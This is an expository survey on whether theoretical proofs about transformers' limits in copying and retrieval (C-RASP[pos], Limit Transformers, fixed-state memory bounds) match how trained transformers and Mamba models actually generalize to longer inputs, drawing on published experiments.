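# Do theoretical limits on copying and retrieval carry over to trained transformers? Evidence from length generalization

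## How transformers copy and retrieve, and what the proofs about them assume

A transformer is a kind of neural network, and nearly all current large language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. A transformer language model takes in text, predicts the next piece, appends it and repeats. Many of the tasks people give these models mainly require reproducing something already in the input, such as quoting a document, passing a setting from a configuration file to a program, or carrying a result from the model's working into its final answer.

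Several proofs show that idealized transformers cannot reliably copy a string, or retrieve one item from it, once the input grows long enough, or that they cannot learn to do so from shorter examples. In tests of trained models, *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at the time of a test) copy random letters almost flawlessly but often write too many or too few letters when copying a long block of one repeated letter. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that every frontier model tested failed on a substantial share of strings with repeated patterns. Those strings fit easily within the models' context windows, the maximum number of tokens a model accepts at once. Whether the proofs explain these failures depends on what each proof assumes.

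### Tokens, attention and layers

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 in the original design), and revises all the vectors layer by layer. It then uses the last layer's vector at the final position to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

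Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. At every position the network multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The attention score between position *i* and position *j* is the dot product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key, and it is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output at position *i* is the average of the values under those weights. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole computation as

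$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops them from growing with $d_k$. For one query with scaled scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, softmax gives position $j$ the weight $e^{s_j}/(e^{s_1}+\dots+e^{s_n})$. The exponential makes softmax selective. If one token out of four scores 5 and the others score 0, it gets about 98% of the weight. In exact arithmetic it never gets all the weight, because every other token keeps a small positive share.

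One such computation is called an attention head, and each layer runs several in parallel, each with its own matrices. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Because layers are stacked, a head in the second layer can use information that a head in the first layer added to the vectors. Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which sets every score for a later position to minus infinity, so each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions.

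### Where position comes in

The attention formula does not include token order. Without a mask, shuffling the input tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way, as Li (2026) derives in the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers*. Designers therefore usually add a positional encoding, which represents each token's position, and the choice of encoding matters a good deal for copying.

Absolute encodings add a position-specific vector to each token's vector at the input. This vector may come from sine and cosine functions of the position, as in the original transformer, or from a learned table, which has no entries for positions beyond its last row. Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates each query and key through an angle proportional to its position, so their dot product depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens. Most leading language models use RoPE, according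 to Wen and colleagues. ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens, which favours recent tokens. Some experimental models have no positional encoding (NoPE). They still get information about order from the causal mask, since each position has a different number of tokens to draw on. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that a single layer is enough to recover absolute positions this way.

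A model may be unreliable at position 100,000 even if its formula gives an encoding for that position. In RoPE, each pair of dimensions rotates at its own speed, and the slow pairs may not complete one turn within the training length. Li reports that in LLaMA 2, which has 128 dimensions per head and a training length of 4,096 tokens, 36 of the 128 dimensions never complete a turn during training. On longer inputs, those dimensions reach angles that did not occur in training.

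### The induction head

Researchers understand fairly well how small transformers copy. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of attention heads in different layers that continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the pair raises the probability of B when A appears again.

In the string A B C A, a previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and writes the previous token into the current position's vector. Each position then holds both its own token and the previous one.

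| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own token | A | B | C | A |
| Stored predecessor | none | A | B | C |

The induction head sits in a later layer. Its query at position 4 encodes the current token, A, while its keys encode the stored predecessors. Only position 2 has A as its stored predecessor, so it gets a high score and nearly all the attention weight. The value at position 2 encodes its own token, B, so the head's output raises the logit of B. Once the model has output B, the query at position 5 encodes B and matches the key at position 3, so the model outputs C next. By repeating this step, the two heads can reproduce a whole string.

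One layer is not enough because B and the second A initially share no information, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. A later layer can find the match only after an earlier layer has stored each token's predecessor. Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence for this mechanism in small attention-only models. For large models, they relied mainly on correlations and identified induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens.

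An anti-induction head works in the opposite direction. It matches the current token to an earlier occurrence of the same token and copies the predecessor stored there, so with C as the query it would return B. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) use this kind of head in *Born a Transformer* to explain copying in reverse.

In the sequence A B C A D A, A has two different successors, B and D. The query at position 6 encodes A, which matches the stored predecessor at both position 2 (which holds B) and position 5 (which holds D). If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, each of the two positions gets about 49% of the weight, and the head outputs an even blend of B and D. Matching on A gives the head no way to tell which of the two is right.

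Matching more tokens helps up to a point. Suppose a model has to copy A B C A D and has produced A B C A so far. Based on the last token alone, the next could be either B or D. The last two tokens, C A, appear together only once in the source, just before D. Matching by content works so well in random text because a short stretch of recent tokens nearly always appears in only one place. If longer patterns also repeat, the ambiguity returns, and in a source of a hundred A's, no stretch of recent A's identifies a single place.

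A transformer can instead match by position, finding the source token by its index or by its distance from a marker such as the start of the string. Repeated tokens don't interfere with this method, but it is awkward to implement with RoPE. Wen and colleagues point out that the distance between the *k*th token of the copy and the *k*th token of the source depends on the string's length, whereas RoPE is better suited to fixed distances. They conjecture that trained models resort to matching by content because it is easier.

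### Copying, retrieval and length generalization

Copying here means reproducing a string from the input token by token, not reciting memorized training data. In the version that Guo and colleagues study, the prompt consists of a start marker, the string, an end-of-input marker and a marker that calls for the copy. The model must then output every token of the string in order, followed by an end-of-sequence token, so it also has to stop in the right place. When the string is one repeated letter, stopping correctly is the only difficulty.

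Retrieval means returning the item in the input that a query picks out. In the tests by Veitsman and colleagues, the string is followed by a separator and a query token, and the model must return the token immediately to the right or left of where the query token occurs in the string. If the query token occurs more than once in the string, the instructions must specify which occurrence counts, such as the first or the last.

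Length generalization means performing correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training. In a typical test, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of about 107 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks, including copying. On most tasks, training lengths went up to 20 and test lengths up to 40. They scored by exact match, so one wrong token made the whole output wrong. Most models did perfectly or nearly so within the training range. Beyond it, models with absolute or rotary positional encodings generalized poorly, while models with no explicit positional encoding (NoPE) did at least as well as those with the best explicit encoding.

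On long strings, exact-match accuracy can be low even when per-token accuracy is high. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, copies 1,000 tokens perfectly only 37% of the time. But theorists care more about performance beyond the training range than about accuracy inside it. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) describes length generalization as a sign that a transformer has learned an underlying algorithm rather than a heuristic tied to particular lengths.

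Length generalization is harder to apply to commercial models. Outsiders rarely know how long the relevant training examples were, so a failure at 1,000 tokens may well fall within the training range. A test can establish only that the input fitted in the context window.

### Four questions inside "can a transformer copy?"

Discussions of copying often run together expressibility, learnability, elicitation and precision, and an answer about one of them can leave the rest open.

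A task is expressible if some setting of the weights performs it. As Guo and colleagues make clear, whether copying is expressible depends on which resources may grow with the input. Computing the next token of a copy is easy if each input length may have its own circuit, but one fixed model cannot copy arbitrary strings of unbounded length. Their framework lies between these two cases. They fix a maximum length *N*, require one set of weights to copy every string up to that length, and work out how width, depth and numerical precision must grow with *N*. This seems the closest of the three to real models, which all have finite context windows.

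Learnability is whether training arrives at weights that also work at greater lengths. The clearest evidence that this is a separate issue comes from addition, where much of the difficulty lies in locating the right digits. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained the same model ten times on sums of up to 40 digits, changing only the random initial weights. All ten runs were perfect within the training range. At 100 digits, the best run scored above 98%, and the scores of the others varied widely. The architecture was the same each time, so weights that handle 100 digits existed for every run, but training did not always find them.

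Elicitation tests whether a pretrained model does a task when prompted. Failure is weak evidence about the architecture, because the model may have an ability that is hard to prompt, or may gain it with a little training. Fine-tuning, or further training on the task itself, helps show whether the architecture is the obstacle. Veitsman and colleagues found that pretrained models return the token to the right of a query more reliably than the token to the left, although the two are equally hard under the theory they used. Fine-tuning largely removed the gap, but they had the resources to fine-tune only GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters.

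Limited numerical precision can by itself make a set of weights that copies perfectly on paper fail on a real chip, because the chip rounds its results. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so a running total of ones gets stuck there. Hardware often keeps such totals in a wider format, which lets them grow larger before they get stuck. More generally, Guo and colleagues use the fact that, with *p* bits of precision, repeatedly adding the same number stops changing the total after at most $2^p$ distinct values.

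### The limits and their idealizations

The proofs about copying and retrieval belong to four families:

- For some tasks, including copying with repeated tokens, no single program works at all lengths in C-RASP[pos], a small formal language of counting and position operations that theorists use to predict length generalization.
- Attention dilution is the loss of weight on the relevant token as irrelevant ones enter the softmax: with a fixed score lead of 5, its share falls from 98% among four tokens to 13% among a thousand.
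- In a long run of one repeated token, rounding or a gradual collapse of the internal vectors can make a run of *n* tokens indistinguishable from a run of *n* + 1.
- A fixed transformer can generate only a limited number of different outputs, so beyond some length there are more strings to copy than outputs available.

Each family assumes its own simplified model of a transformer. The model behind C-RASP[pos] comes from *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which considers an infinite series of transformers with ever larger context windows. For each window size *n*, an idealized learner picks a transformer that performs the task exactly on all inputs up to length *n*/2 and has a complexity penalty close to the minimum. If a single algorithm that uses position only in restricted ways performs the task at every length,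 then for all large enough *n* the chosen transformer is also correct on all inputs up to length *n*.

Ordinary training differs from this. It doesn't use every possible string up to half the context window, and it lacks the penalty's term against attention between far-apart positions, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random initialization has a similar effect. Their proof covers absolute encodings and NoPE, but the support for RoPE is so far experimental.

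They also multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length. With a score lead of $a$, the relevant token's weight becomes $n^a/(n^a+n-1)$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows whenever $a$ exceeds 1. The framework thus assumes away attention dilution. A model without this scaling could still fail from dilution on a task that has a C-RASP[pos] program.

"From some *n* onward" does not specify how long the training inputs must be. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first estimates, for simplified models of one and two layers. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, then proved that with two or more layers, the required length can grow faster than any computable function of the size of the program to be learned, so no general procedure can bound it. With fixed-precision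 arithmetic, the growth drops to exponential. Yang and colleagues assume a learner that sees every string up to a given length and fits them all perfectly, and they argue that real training can only be harder. That is fair for the hardest programs of a given size, but it does not show that copying, or any other particular task, needs enormously long training examples.

Henry and colleagues also consider the number of training examples. If the training strings are shorter than a task-dependent length *C*, no number of them guarantees length generalization. At length *C* a guarantee exists, but it may require on the order of $s^C$ samples, where *s* is the size of the alphabet. Somewhat longer strings reduce that number steeply, so a few long examples can help more than many short ones.

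| Proof | Lengths covered | Learner | Positional encoding | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | All, past an unspecified point | Near-simplest fit to every input up to half the window | Absolute or none | Exact, except for rounding inside attention |
| Yang and colleagues | All | Perfect fit to every string up to a set length | None | Growing precision inside attention, or fixed precision |
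| Henry and colleagues | All | A transformer that fits *N* sampled strings | None | Fixed precision |
| Guo and colleagues (impossibility result) | Up to a chosen maximum | None; the result holds for any weights | None, or a distance penalty that levels off | Rounded sums, added left to right |

### When a limit carries over

Success at any particular length, such as copying 1,000 tokens perfectly, does not refute a theorem about all sufficiently long inputs, because failures might begin at 2,000 tokens or at two billion. Failure at 1,000 tokens is only weak evidence for the theorem, since accuracy tends to fall with length for many reasons and all four families predict some decline.

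Comparisons at a fixed length are more informative. If a model copies a random string of 1,000 letters but fails on an equally long string full of repeated patterns, length alone cannot be the cause, and the result supports a proof that predicts failure on repetition. The type of error is also evidence. If the model loses track of run length, its copies should go on too long, whereas if attention is diluted, the weight on the right token should fall as distractors accumulate. We can reasonably say that a limit carries over when a trained model fails on the inputs where the proof predicts failure, succeeds on matched inputs outside the proof's limit, and makes the kind of error the proof implies.

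Interventions can strengthen or overturn that verdict. When fine-tuning removes a failure, even on inputs longer than the fine-tuning examples, the theoretical limit did not prevent the model from succeeding at those lengths. The positional encoding was probably part of the cause if changing it removes the failure. Failures at lengths within the training range need separate treatment, because a theory of length generalization covers only longer inputs.

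## Copying random strings by matching recent tokens

Small trained transformers copied random strings largely as theory shows is possible. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy very long random strings by matching recent tokens, and found signs of the same method in a transformer they trained. They also proved that a model with a fixed amount of memory cannot copy strings beyond a certain length. The fixed-memory models they trained failed far below that length, and later work traced much of the failure to training.

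### The two-layer construction

The construction extends the induction head from matching one token to matching *n*. It finds where the last *n* tokens of the copy so far (an n-gram) appear in the source and outputs the token that follows them.

For this to work, the first layer has to record at every position which tokens came just before. Jelassi and colleagues designed a positional encoding called Hard-ALiBi for this purpose. It gives some heads a short window and sets every score outside it to minus infinity, whereas ALiBi applies a gradual penalty. The remaining heads get no positional information. A head that scores everything in a three-token window equally outputs the average of those three tokens' vectors. Three times that average minus twice the average from a two-token window is the vector of the token two places back. With windows of every size from 1 to *n* + 1, the layer can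 recover the current token and each of the *n* before it, in order.

The second layer needs only one head, with no positional encoding. The key at each position encodes the *n* tokens before it, the value encodes the token itself, and the query encodes the *n* most recent tokens. A full match gets a score of *n*, and a partial match always scores slightly less. The construction multiplies these scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the maximum string length. Up to that length, nearly all the attention weight stays on the full match, so attention dilution is not a problem.

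At the start of the copy, fewer than *n* tokens have been copied, so the construction matches by position instead. It pairs the first few positions after the copy marker with the first few after the start marker.

Jelassi and colleagues proved that, for strings of up to $k^n$ tokens over an alphabet of $k$ symbols, this transformer's error rate is below the probability that some n-gram occurs twice in the source. The guarantee covers only the copied tokens, not whether the model stops after the last one. The proof shows that a transformer can represent this copying algorithm, but not that it would learn the algorithm through training.

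### How often an n-gram repeats

The chance of a repeat in a random string follows from the same reasoning as the chance that two people in a room share a birthday. A string of length $L$ has about $L^2/2$ pairs of positions, and the n-grams at any given pair agree with probability $k^{-n}$. The expected number of repeats is therefore about

$$\frac{L^2}{2k^n}$$

When this number is small, it is also roughly the probability of at least one repeat. The bound that Jelassi and colleagues prove, $L^2k^{-n}$, is twice as large. For 1,000 random letters from a 26-letter alphabet, the estimate gives:

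| Tokens matched (*n*) | Possible n-grams | Expected repeats | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17,576 | 28 | Nearly 100% |
| 4 | 456,976 | 1.1 | About 65% |
| 5 | 11.9 million | 0.04 | About 4% |
| 6 | 309 million | 0.002 | About 0.2% |

Matching one more token makes repeats 26 times rarer, so the string can be about five times longer (the square root of 26) with the same risk of a repeat. The network's width grows only in proportion to *n*, so the length it can copy grows exponentially with width.

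A model has to match many more tokens when the alphabet is small. In a random string of 1,000 zeros and ones, it would have to match about 23 to bring the risk down to a few percent. The estimate doesn't apply to strings with built-in repetition, such as a list in which the same long entry appears twice.

### Training on 50 tokens and testing on 1,000

To test whether training produces such a solution, Jelassi and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers of about 160 million parameters from scratch on random strings of letters. The strings had at most 50 tokens, and they trained every model until it copied perfectly within that range. They then tested the models on strings of up to 1,000 tokens, scoring by exact match.

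The positional encoding made a large difference. Accuracy fell much faster with RoPE than with ALiBi or NoPE, both of which declined gradually as the strings got longer. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that RoPE's rotations change the computation more on long inputs than the other two encodings do. With Hard-ALiBi, copying was almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens. Each training input contained several short examples packed into 420 tokens, so the longest test strings were more than twice as long as any training input.

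Near-perfect copying doesn't show how the model copies, so they ran a second test on the Hard-ALiBi model. They took random strings and overwrote one n-gram with a duplicate of another, so that the same *n* tokens appeared twice, typically followed by different tokens. Accuracy stayed about the same for duplicates of up to four tokens and began to fall at five. The model's accuracy at different lengths also matched that of an ideal program that copies by looking up 5-grams. By the estimate above, such a program would copy about 96% of 1,000-letter strings correctly.

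The best Hard-ALiBi model in their search had six heads with windows, the number the construction needs for *n* = 5. This fits the construction but could be a coincidence. It isn't strong evidence on its own, because a 12-layer model could chain several windows to reach further back.

The experimental results agree closely with the theory. The trained model succeeds on random strings and does worse on similar strings with a duplicated 5-gram, where the construction would also have difficulty. But the theorem only guarantees success on strings without repeats. It doesn't prove that transformers must fail on the others. The drop on duplicates is therefore evidence about the method this model learned, and another transformer might copy the same strings successfully by position.

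### What a fixed-size state can hold

A transformer keeps a key and a value for every token it has read, so its memory grows with the input. Recurrent networks read one token at a time and update a state of fixed size, so they need fewer computing resources for long inputs. The LSTM is an older recurrent network. Mamba, from 2023, belongs to a newer family called state-space models.

Jelassi and colleagues proved a limit that applies to all of them. Once the model has read the source and the copy marker, everything it outputs depends on its state alone. A state of $b$ bits has at most $2^b$ possible values, so the model can produce at most $2^b$ different copies, whereas there are $k^L$ possible source strings. Its accuracy on random strings therefore satisfies

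$$\text{accuracy}\le\frac{2^b}{k^L}$$

Once the string carries more bits than the state can hold, each additional letter divides this ceiling by 26. The argument holds for any weights, any number of parameters and any amount of computation per token, so training cannot get around it. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) shows that the same counting applies to retrieval from tables of facts that a model must look up later.

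In practice, though, the limit is high. A state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each has 32,000 bits, and a random letter carries about 4.7 bits, so the proof's limit for such a state is about 6,800 letters.

### The LSTM and Mamba failures

Jelassi and colleagues put Mamba and an LSTM through the same test. Both eventually learned to copy strings of up to 50 tokens, and both dropped to zero almost immediately beyond that. They were also slow to learn. On strings of up to 300 tokens, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, and the LSTM did not learn the task at all. (The LSTM was smaller, at about 40 million parameters, because larger ones were hard to train.)

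These failures are in the direction the proof predicts, but the proof can't explain them. The Mamba model had 24 layers, each with at least 1,024 channels and 32 state numbers per channel, so its state held at least 786,000 numbers. Even at one bit per number, it could store more than 150 times the 4,700 bits in a thousand random letters. Jelassi and colleagues had noted that a model might have enough memory for the input and still not learn to use it.

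Two retrieval tests give better evidence that memory demand matters. The models received a string and an n-gram from it, and had to return the tokens that follow the n-gram. Training strings had at most 30 tokens. When the n-gram came after the string, a model had to retain the whole string. The fixed-state models did poorly on longer strings, while transformers lost little accuracy up to 100 tokens. When the n-gram came first, a model could ignore everything until the match appeared. The fixed-state models generalized perfectly in this case and did better than the transformers with NoPE and ALiBi.

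### Pretrained Pythia and Mamba models

The same gap appeared in pretrained language models. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia transformers of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters with Mamba models of similar sizes. Both had trained on the same text collection, and Mamba was slightly better at predicting it, so weaker language modelling can't explain Mamba's results.

In the copying test, the prompt contained a passage of web text twice, followed by its first word, and the model had to complete a third copy. The smallest Pythia did far better than the largest Mamba. Shuffling the words lowered accuracy in both families, but more in Mamba, whose largest model copied no 300-token string correctly. Shuffled text is harder to compress, which would matter most to a model that has to store the passage in a fixed-size state.

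In the retrieval test, each model received a synthetic phone book of random names and numbers and had to give one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, the 410-million-parameter Pythia beat the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba. Neither family was fine-tuned for these tasks, so the results reflect how well prompting elicits each model's abilities as well as its architecture.

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) repeats the phone-book test with 8-billion-parameter models, all trained on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. The transformer was nearly perfect up to 4,096 tokens, its full training length. Mamba and its successor Mamba-2 began making mistakes at about 500 tokens. Their wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places, so the state had kept an approximate version of the entry. Putting the name to be looked up before the phone book helped,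 but accuracy still declined well within the training length.

### Memory or training?

Later experiments suggest that much of Mamba's trouble with copying came from training. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2024) reused the code from *Repeat After Me* and changed only the initial weights, so that Mamba's layers started out working more like attention. Mamba then learned to copy strings twice as long as those in training. With the new initialization, a Mamba-2 with a state size of 32 did about as well as one with a state size of 512 and the usual initialization. Larger states also helped much more than before, as expected from the proof once training is no longer the bottleneck. However, the models still did not generalize well to strings much longer than those in training.

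Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, found that Mamba learns the copying task only within a narrow range of learning rates, whereas a transformer learns it across a wide range. Mamba's results also depended on its shape. A 24-layer model with 150 million parameters, as deep and as wide as the Mamba in *Repeat After Me*, scored 16%, while a wider 12-layer model with the same number of parameters scored 100%. If both had the same number of state entries per channel, the wider model had about 30% less state in total, so a larger memory can't explain its success.

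The length problem may arise partly because long inputs push the state to values it never took in training. To test this, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, started each training sequence from the final state of a different one. They trained a small Mamba-2 on strings of 50 to 100 tokens and tested it on strings of 300. The share of correct characters rose from 27% to 47%, a clear improvement but still far from exact copying.

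None of this contradicts the fixed-state proof. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that, after dedicated training, the number of facts a simple fixed-state layer can recall grows roughly in proportion to its state size, as the counting argument implies. However, the layer used its state inefficiently. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, it needed about 32 state numbers to store each 13-bit fact.

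In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) extended the limit to any task in which the number of likely outputs keeps growing, even if the model can write out intermediate steps first. They also found that a model can get around the limit by reading and writing an external memory as it works. A Mamba trained this way on sums of up to 5 digits could add 1,000-digit numbers.

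A more common remedy is to add some attention back. Trockman and colleagues replaced one layer of an eight-layer Mamba with a single attention head. After training on 50-token strings, the model copied 100-token strings perfectly. Several strong open-weight models now mix attention layers with fixed-state layers. Qwen3.5, for example, has three fixed-state layers for every attention layer, according to *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026). The fixed-state proof doesn't cover such hybrids, because the memory of their attention layers grows with the input.

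### Later limits on the transformer result

For transformers, the good result at 1,000 tokens depends on both the model and the strings. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) describes pretrained transformers fine-tuned on random strings of up to 50 tokens. They copy almost perfectly up to a length that varies by model, then fail abruptly.

Repetition is the more serious restriction. Guo and colleagues found that Hard-ALiBi models do badly on long runs of a single letter, even when the training data includes such runs. Wen and colleagues point out that the n-gram construction is not guaranteed to work on strings with repeated substrings. No C-RASP[pos] program exists for copying with repeated tokens.

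## A theory of which copying and retrieval tasks generalize to longer inputs

Some researchers predict length generalization by describing a transformer's computation as a short program. If one such program performs a task at every input length, they expect a transformer trained on short inputs to handle longer ones too. Such a program exists for copying strings whose tokens are all different, but not for copying arbitrary strings. As predicted, small transformers trained on these tasks have generalized to longer inputs on the first but not the second.

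### The RASP-L conjecture

RASP is a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A RASP program takes a sequence and returns one of the same length. It can change each element separately, as a feed-forward network does, or combine elements from different positions with an operation modelled on an attention head. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

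Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, considered RASP too permissive because it allows any arithmetic on positions, such as halving an index, and a transformer may need different weights to do this at each input length. In their restricted version, RASP-L (for "learnable"), the only operations a program can perform on positions are comparing two of them and moving to the next or previous one.

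"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?" (Zhou et al., 2023) conjectures that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program performs the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out shorter programs that fit it but fail on longer inputs. In one task, a model trained on sequences of a single length did not generalize at all. The paper doesn't claim that the trained weights resemble the program, only that the program's existence predicts generalization.

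Copying provided a clear test of the theory. In one version, every token in the string was different, and models trained on strings of up to 40 tokens copied 50-token strings perfectly. In the other, the strings contained only two symbols, and the models failed on longer strings. An induction head, which is easy to write in RASP-L, solves the first version but doesn't help with the second. Matching by position would solve the second, but the model would have to subtract the string's length from the current index to find each copied token's source, and RASP-L forbids that subtraction.

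Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to help models generalize on tasks where they had failed. In their usual formats, addition and parity (deciding whether a string has an even number of ones) lack a simple RASP-L program, and models did no better than chance on inputs five tokens longer than those in training. Adding marker tokens and either a more convenient order or intermediate steps made short programs possible. Most runs then generalized to 50 digits or bits, provided the training examples were over 40 digits long for addition and over 35 bits long for parity.

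A weakness of the conjecture, as Huang and colleagues point out, was that nobody had fully formalized RASP-L, so nobody could prove that a task had no RASP-L program. A programmer who failed to find one might just have missed it.

### One object for all lengths

Huang and colleagues proved the conjecture for their idealized learner, which picks a near-simplest transformer for each window size. To describe what the learner converges to, they needed a single model that works at every length. An ordinary transformer with absolute encodings can't, because with fixed width and precision it can distinguish only a limited number of positions.

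They therefore defined the Limit Transformer, which has an unlimited window and a fixed width. It differs from an ordinary transformer mainly in its attention scores, which include an extra term for position:

$$\text{score}(i,j)=q_i\cdot k_j+\phi(i,j)$$

Here $q_i$ is the query at position $i$, $k_j$ is the key at position $j$, and $\phi$ is a function of the two positions. The theorem concerns Limit Transformers in which $\phi$ is local, meaning that it depends only on the distance between the two positions and is zero beyond some fixed distance. The position vectors must also be periodic, repeating after a fixed number of positions. Such a model can find the token three places back or pick out every even position, but it can't copy strings of any length by position, because that requires finding the token one string-length back.

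The theory requires locality because training data with inputs of up to 50 tokens, for example, don't determine how strongly positions 80 apart should attend to each other. The learner's penalty determines these long-distance terms instead, by pushing them toward zero. The penalty also increases with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights, but not with width.

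Huang and colleagues proved that two statements about a task are equivalent:

- Some local, periodic Limit Transformer performs the task at every length.
- The penalty of the transformers that the learner picks stays below some fixed ceiling, and from some window size onward, every one of them is correct on all inputs that fit its window.

The proof that the first statement implies the second works by elimination. If the penalty is bounded, the learner can choose among only finitely many underlying algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input of finite length, so once the training inputs are long enough to include such a failure for every wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain. Most of the technical work goes into showing that the learner cannot keep finding new algorithms by adding positional attention at ever greater distances.

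### C-RASP[pos] and a program for copying unique tokens

Limit Transformers are awkward to design by hand, so Huang and colleagues extended C-RASP, a counting language by Yang and Chiang, with local and periodic operations. They proved that a Limit Transformer can run any program in the extended language, which Veitsman and colleagues call C-RASP[pos] for short in *Born a Transformer*. Each line of a program computes either a truth value or a count at every position *i*.

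| Operation | Result at position *i* |
|---|---|
| Token test | True if the token at *i* is a given symbol |
| Logic | "Not" and "and", applied to earlier truth values |
| Periodic test | True if *i* has a given remainder, for example if *i* is even |
| Count | The number of positions up to *i* where an earlier line is true |
| Local count | The same, but only at fixed distances from *i*, such as one place back |
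| Arithmetic | Sums and differences of counts, the constant 1, and a choice between two counts |
| Comparison | True if one count is at most as large as another |

The language has no operation for fetching the token at position *k*, or for multiplying two counts.

A program for copying unique tokens needs only three kinds of line. The version below follows the construction by Huang and colleagues, with the same marker, #, before and after the source. The program contains these lines for every pair of symbols *a* and *b*:

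```
previous_is[a](i) = (number of j with j = i-1 and token(j) = a) >= 1

pair_seen[a,b](i) = (number of j <= i with token(j) = b
                     and previous_is[a](j)) >= 1

next_is[b](i)     = for some a: token(i) = a and pair_seen[a,b](i)
```

At each step, the model outputs the symbol *b* for which `next_is[b]` is true at the last position. With the input # A C B #, the program runs as follows:

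| Last token | Matching pair in the source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| # | # A | A |
| A | A C | C |
| C | C B | B |
| B | B # | # (stop) |

This program implements an induction head. The first line acts as the previous-token head, and the other two find the match. If the source were A B A C, both `next_is[B]` and `next_is[C]` would be true after the first A, and the program could not determine which token comes next.

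For any fixed *n*, a C-RASP[pos] program can also match the last *n* tokens, with a special rule for the start of the copy. The theory therefore covers the n-gram method that Jelassi and colleagues studied, but no fixed *n* works for copying every string.

The claim that unique copying works "at every length" is difficult to square with a fixed alphabet. With 150 symbols, a string without repeats can't be longer than 150 tokens, so the theorem seems not to apply to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues get around this by treating the task as a special case of the general induction-head task, which has no maximum length, or by having the model copy the same string over and over. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct solution, an extension called C\*-RASP that allows an unlimited alphabet and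 has a similar guarantee.

### Why no Limit Transformer copies arbitrary strings

The impossibility proof treats copying as a communication problem. Suppose Alice holds the *N*-token source string and Bob has to produce the copy. Bob's positions attend to Alice's, so in general he would need the key and value at each of her positions.

With a local, periodic Limit Transformer, Bob needs far less information. The model rounds its attention scores, so Alice can sort her positions into a fixed number of groups, where any query of Bob's gives every position in a group the same score. Distance matters only for the few positions close to Bob's half, because $\phi$ is zero farther away. Bob can therefore compute his attention output from the number of positions in each group and the sum of their value vectors. Each takes on the order of log *N* bits to send. They repeat this for every layer, for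 a total of $C\log N$ bits, where $C$ depends on the transformer but not on the string.

A message of $C\log_2 N$ bits has $N^C$ possible values, whereas there are $2^N$ strings of zeros and ones. The second number always overtakes the first eventually. If $C$ were 100, the messages would run out at about 1,000 tokens. Beyond that point, two different strings must give the same message, so Bob produces the same copy for both, and at least one copy is wrong. (Huang and colleagues derive the contradiction from a standard result about checking whether two strings are equal.)

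The argument resembles the one against fixed-memory models. With position restricted in this way, the information a transformer can use about the source grows only logarithmically with length.

This proof doesn't explain why repetition is the problem, so Huang and colleagues give a second one. It uses strings in which long runs of a filler token separate the meaningful tokens. No C-RASP[pos] program can reliably detect whether two b's occur with only filler between them. A program that copied every such string would have to detect this to determine whether to output a b after the filler. For the same reason, no C-RASP[pos] program exists for the flip-flop language, which tests recall of the most recently written value.

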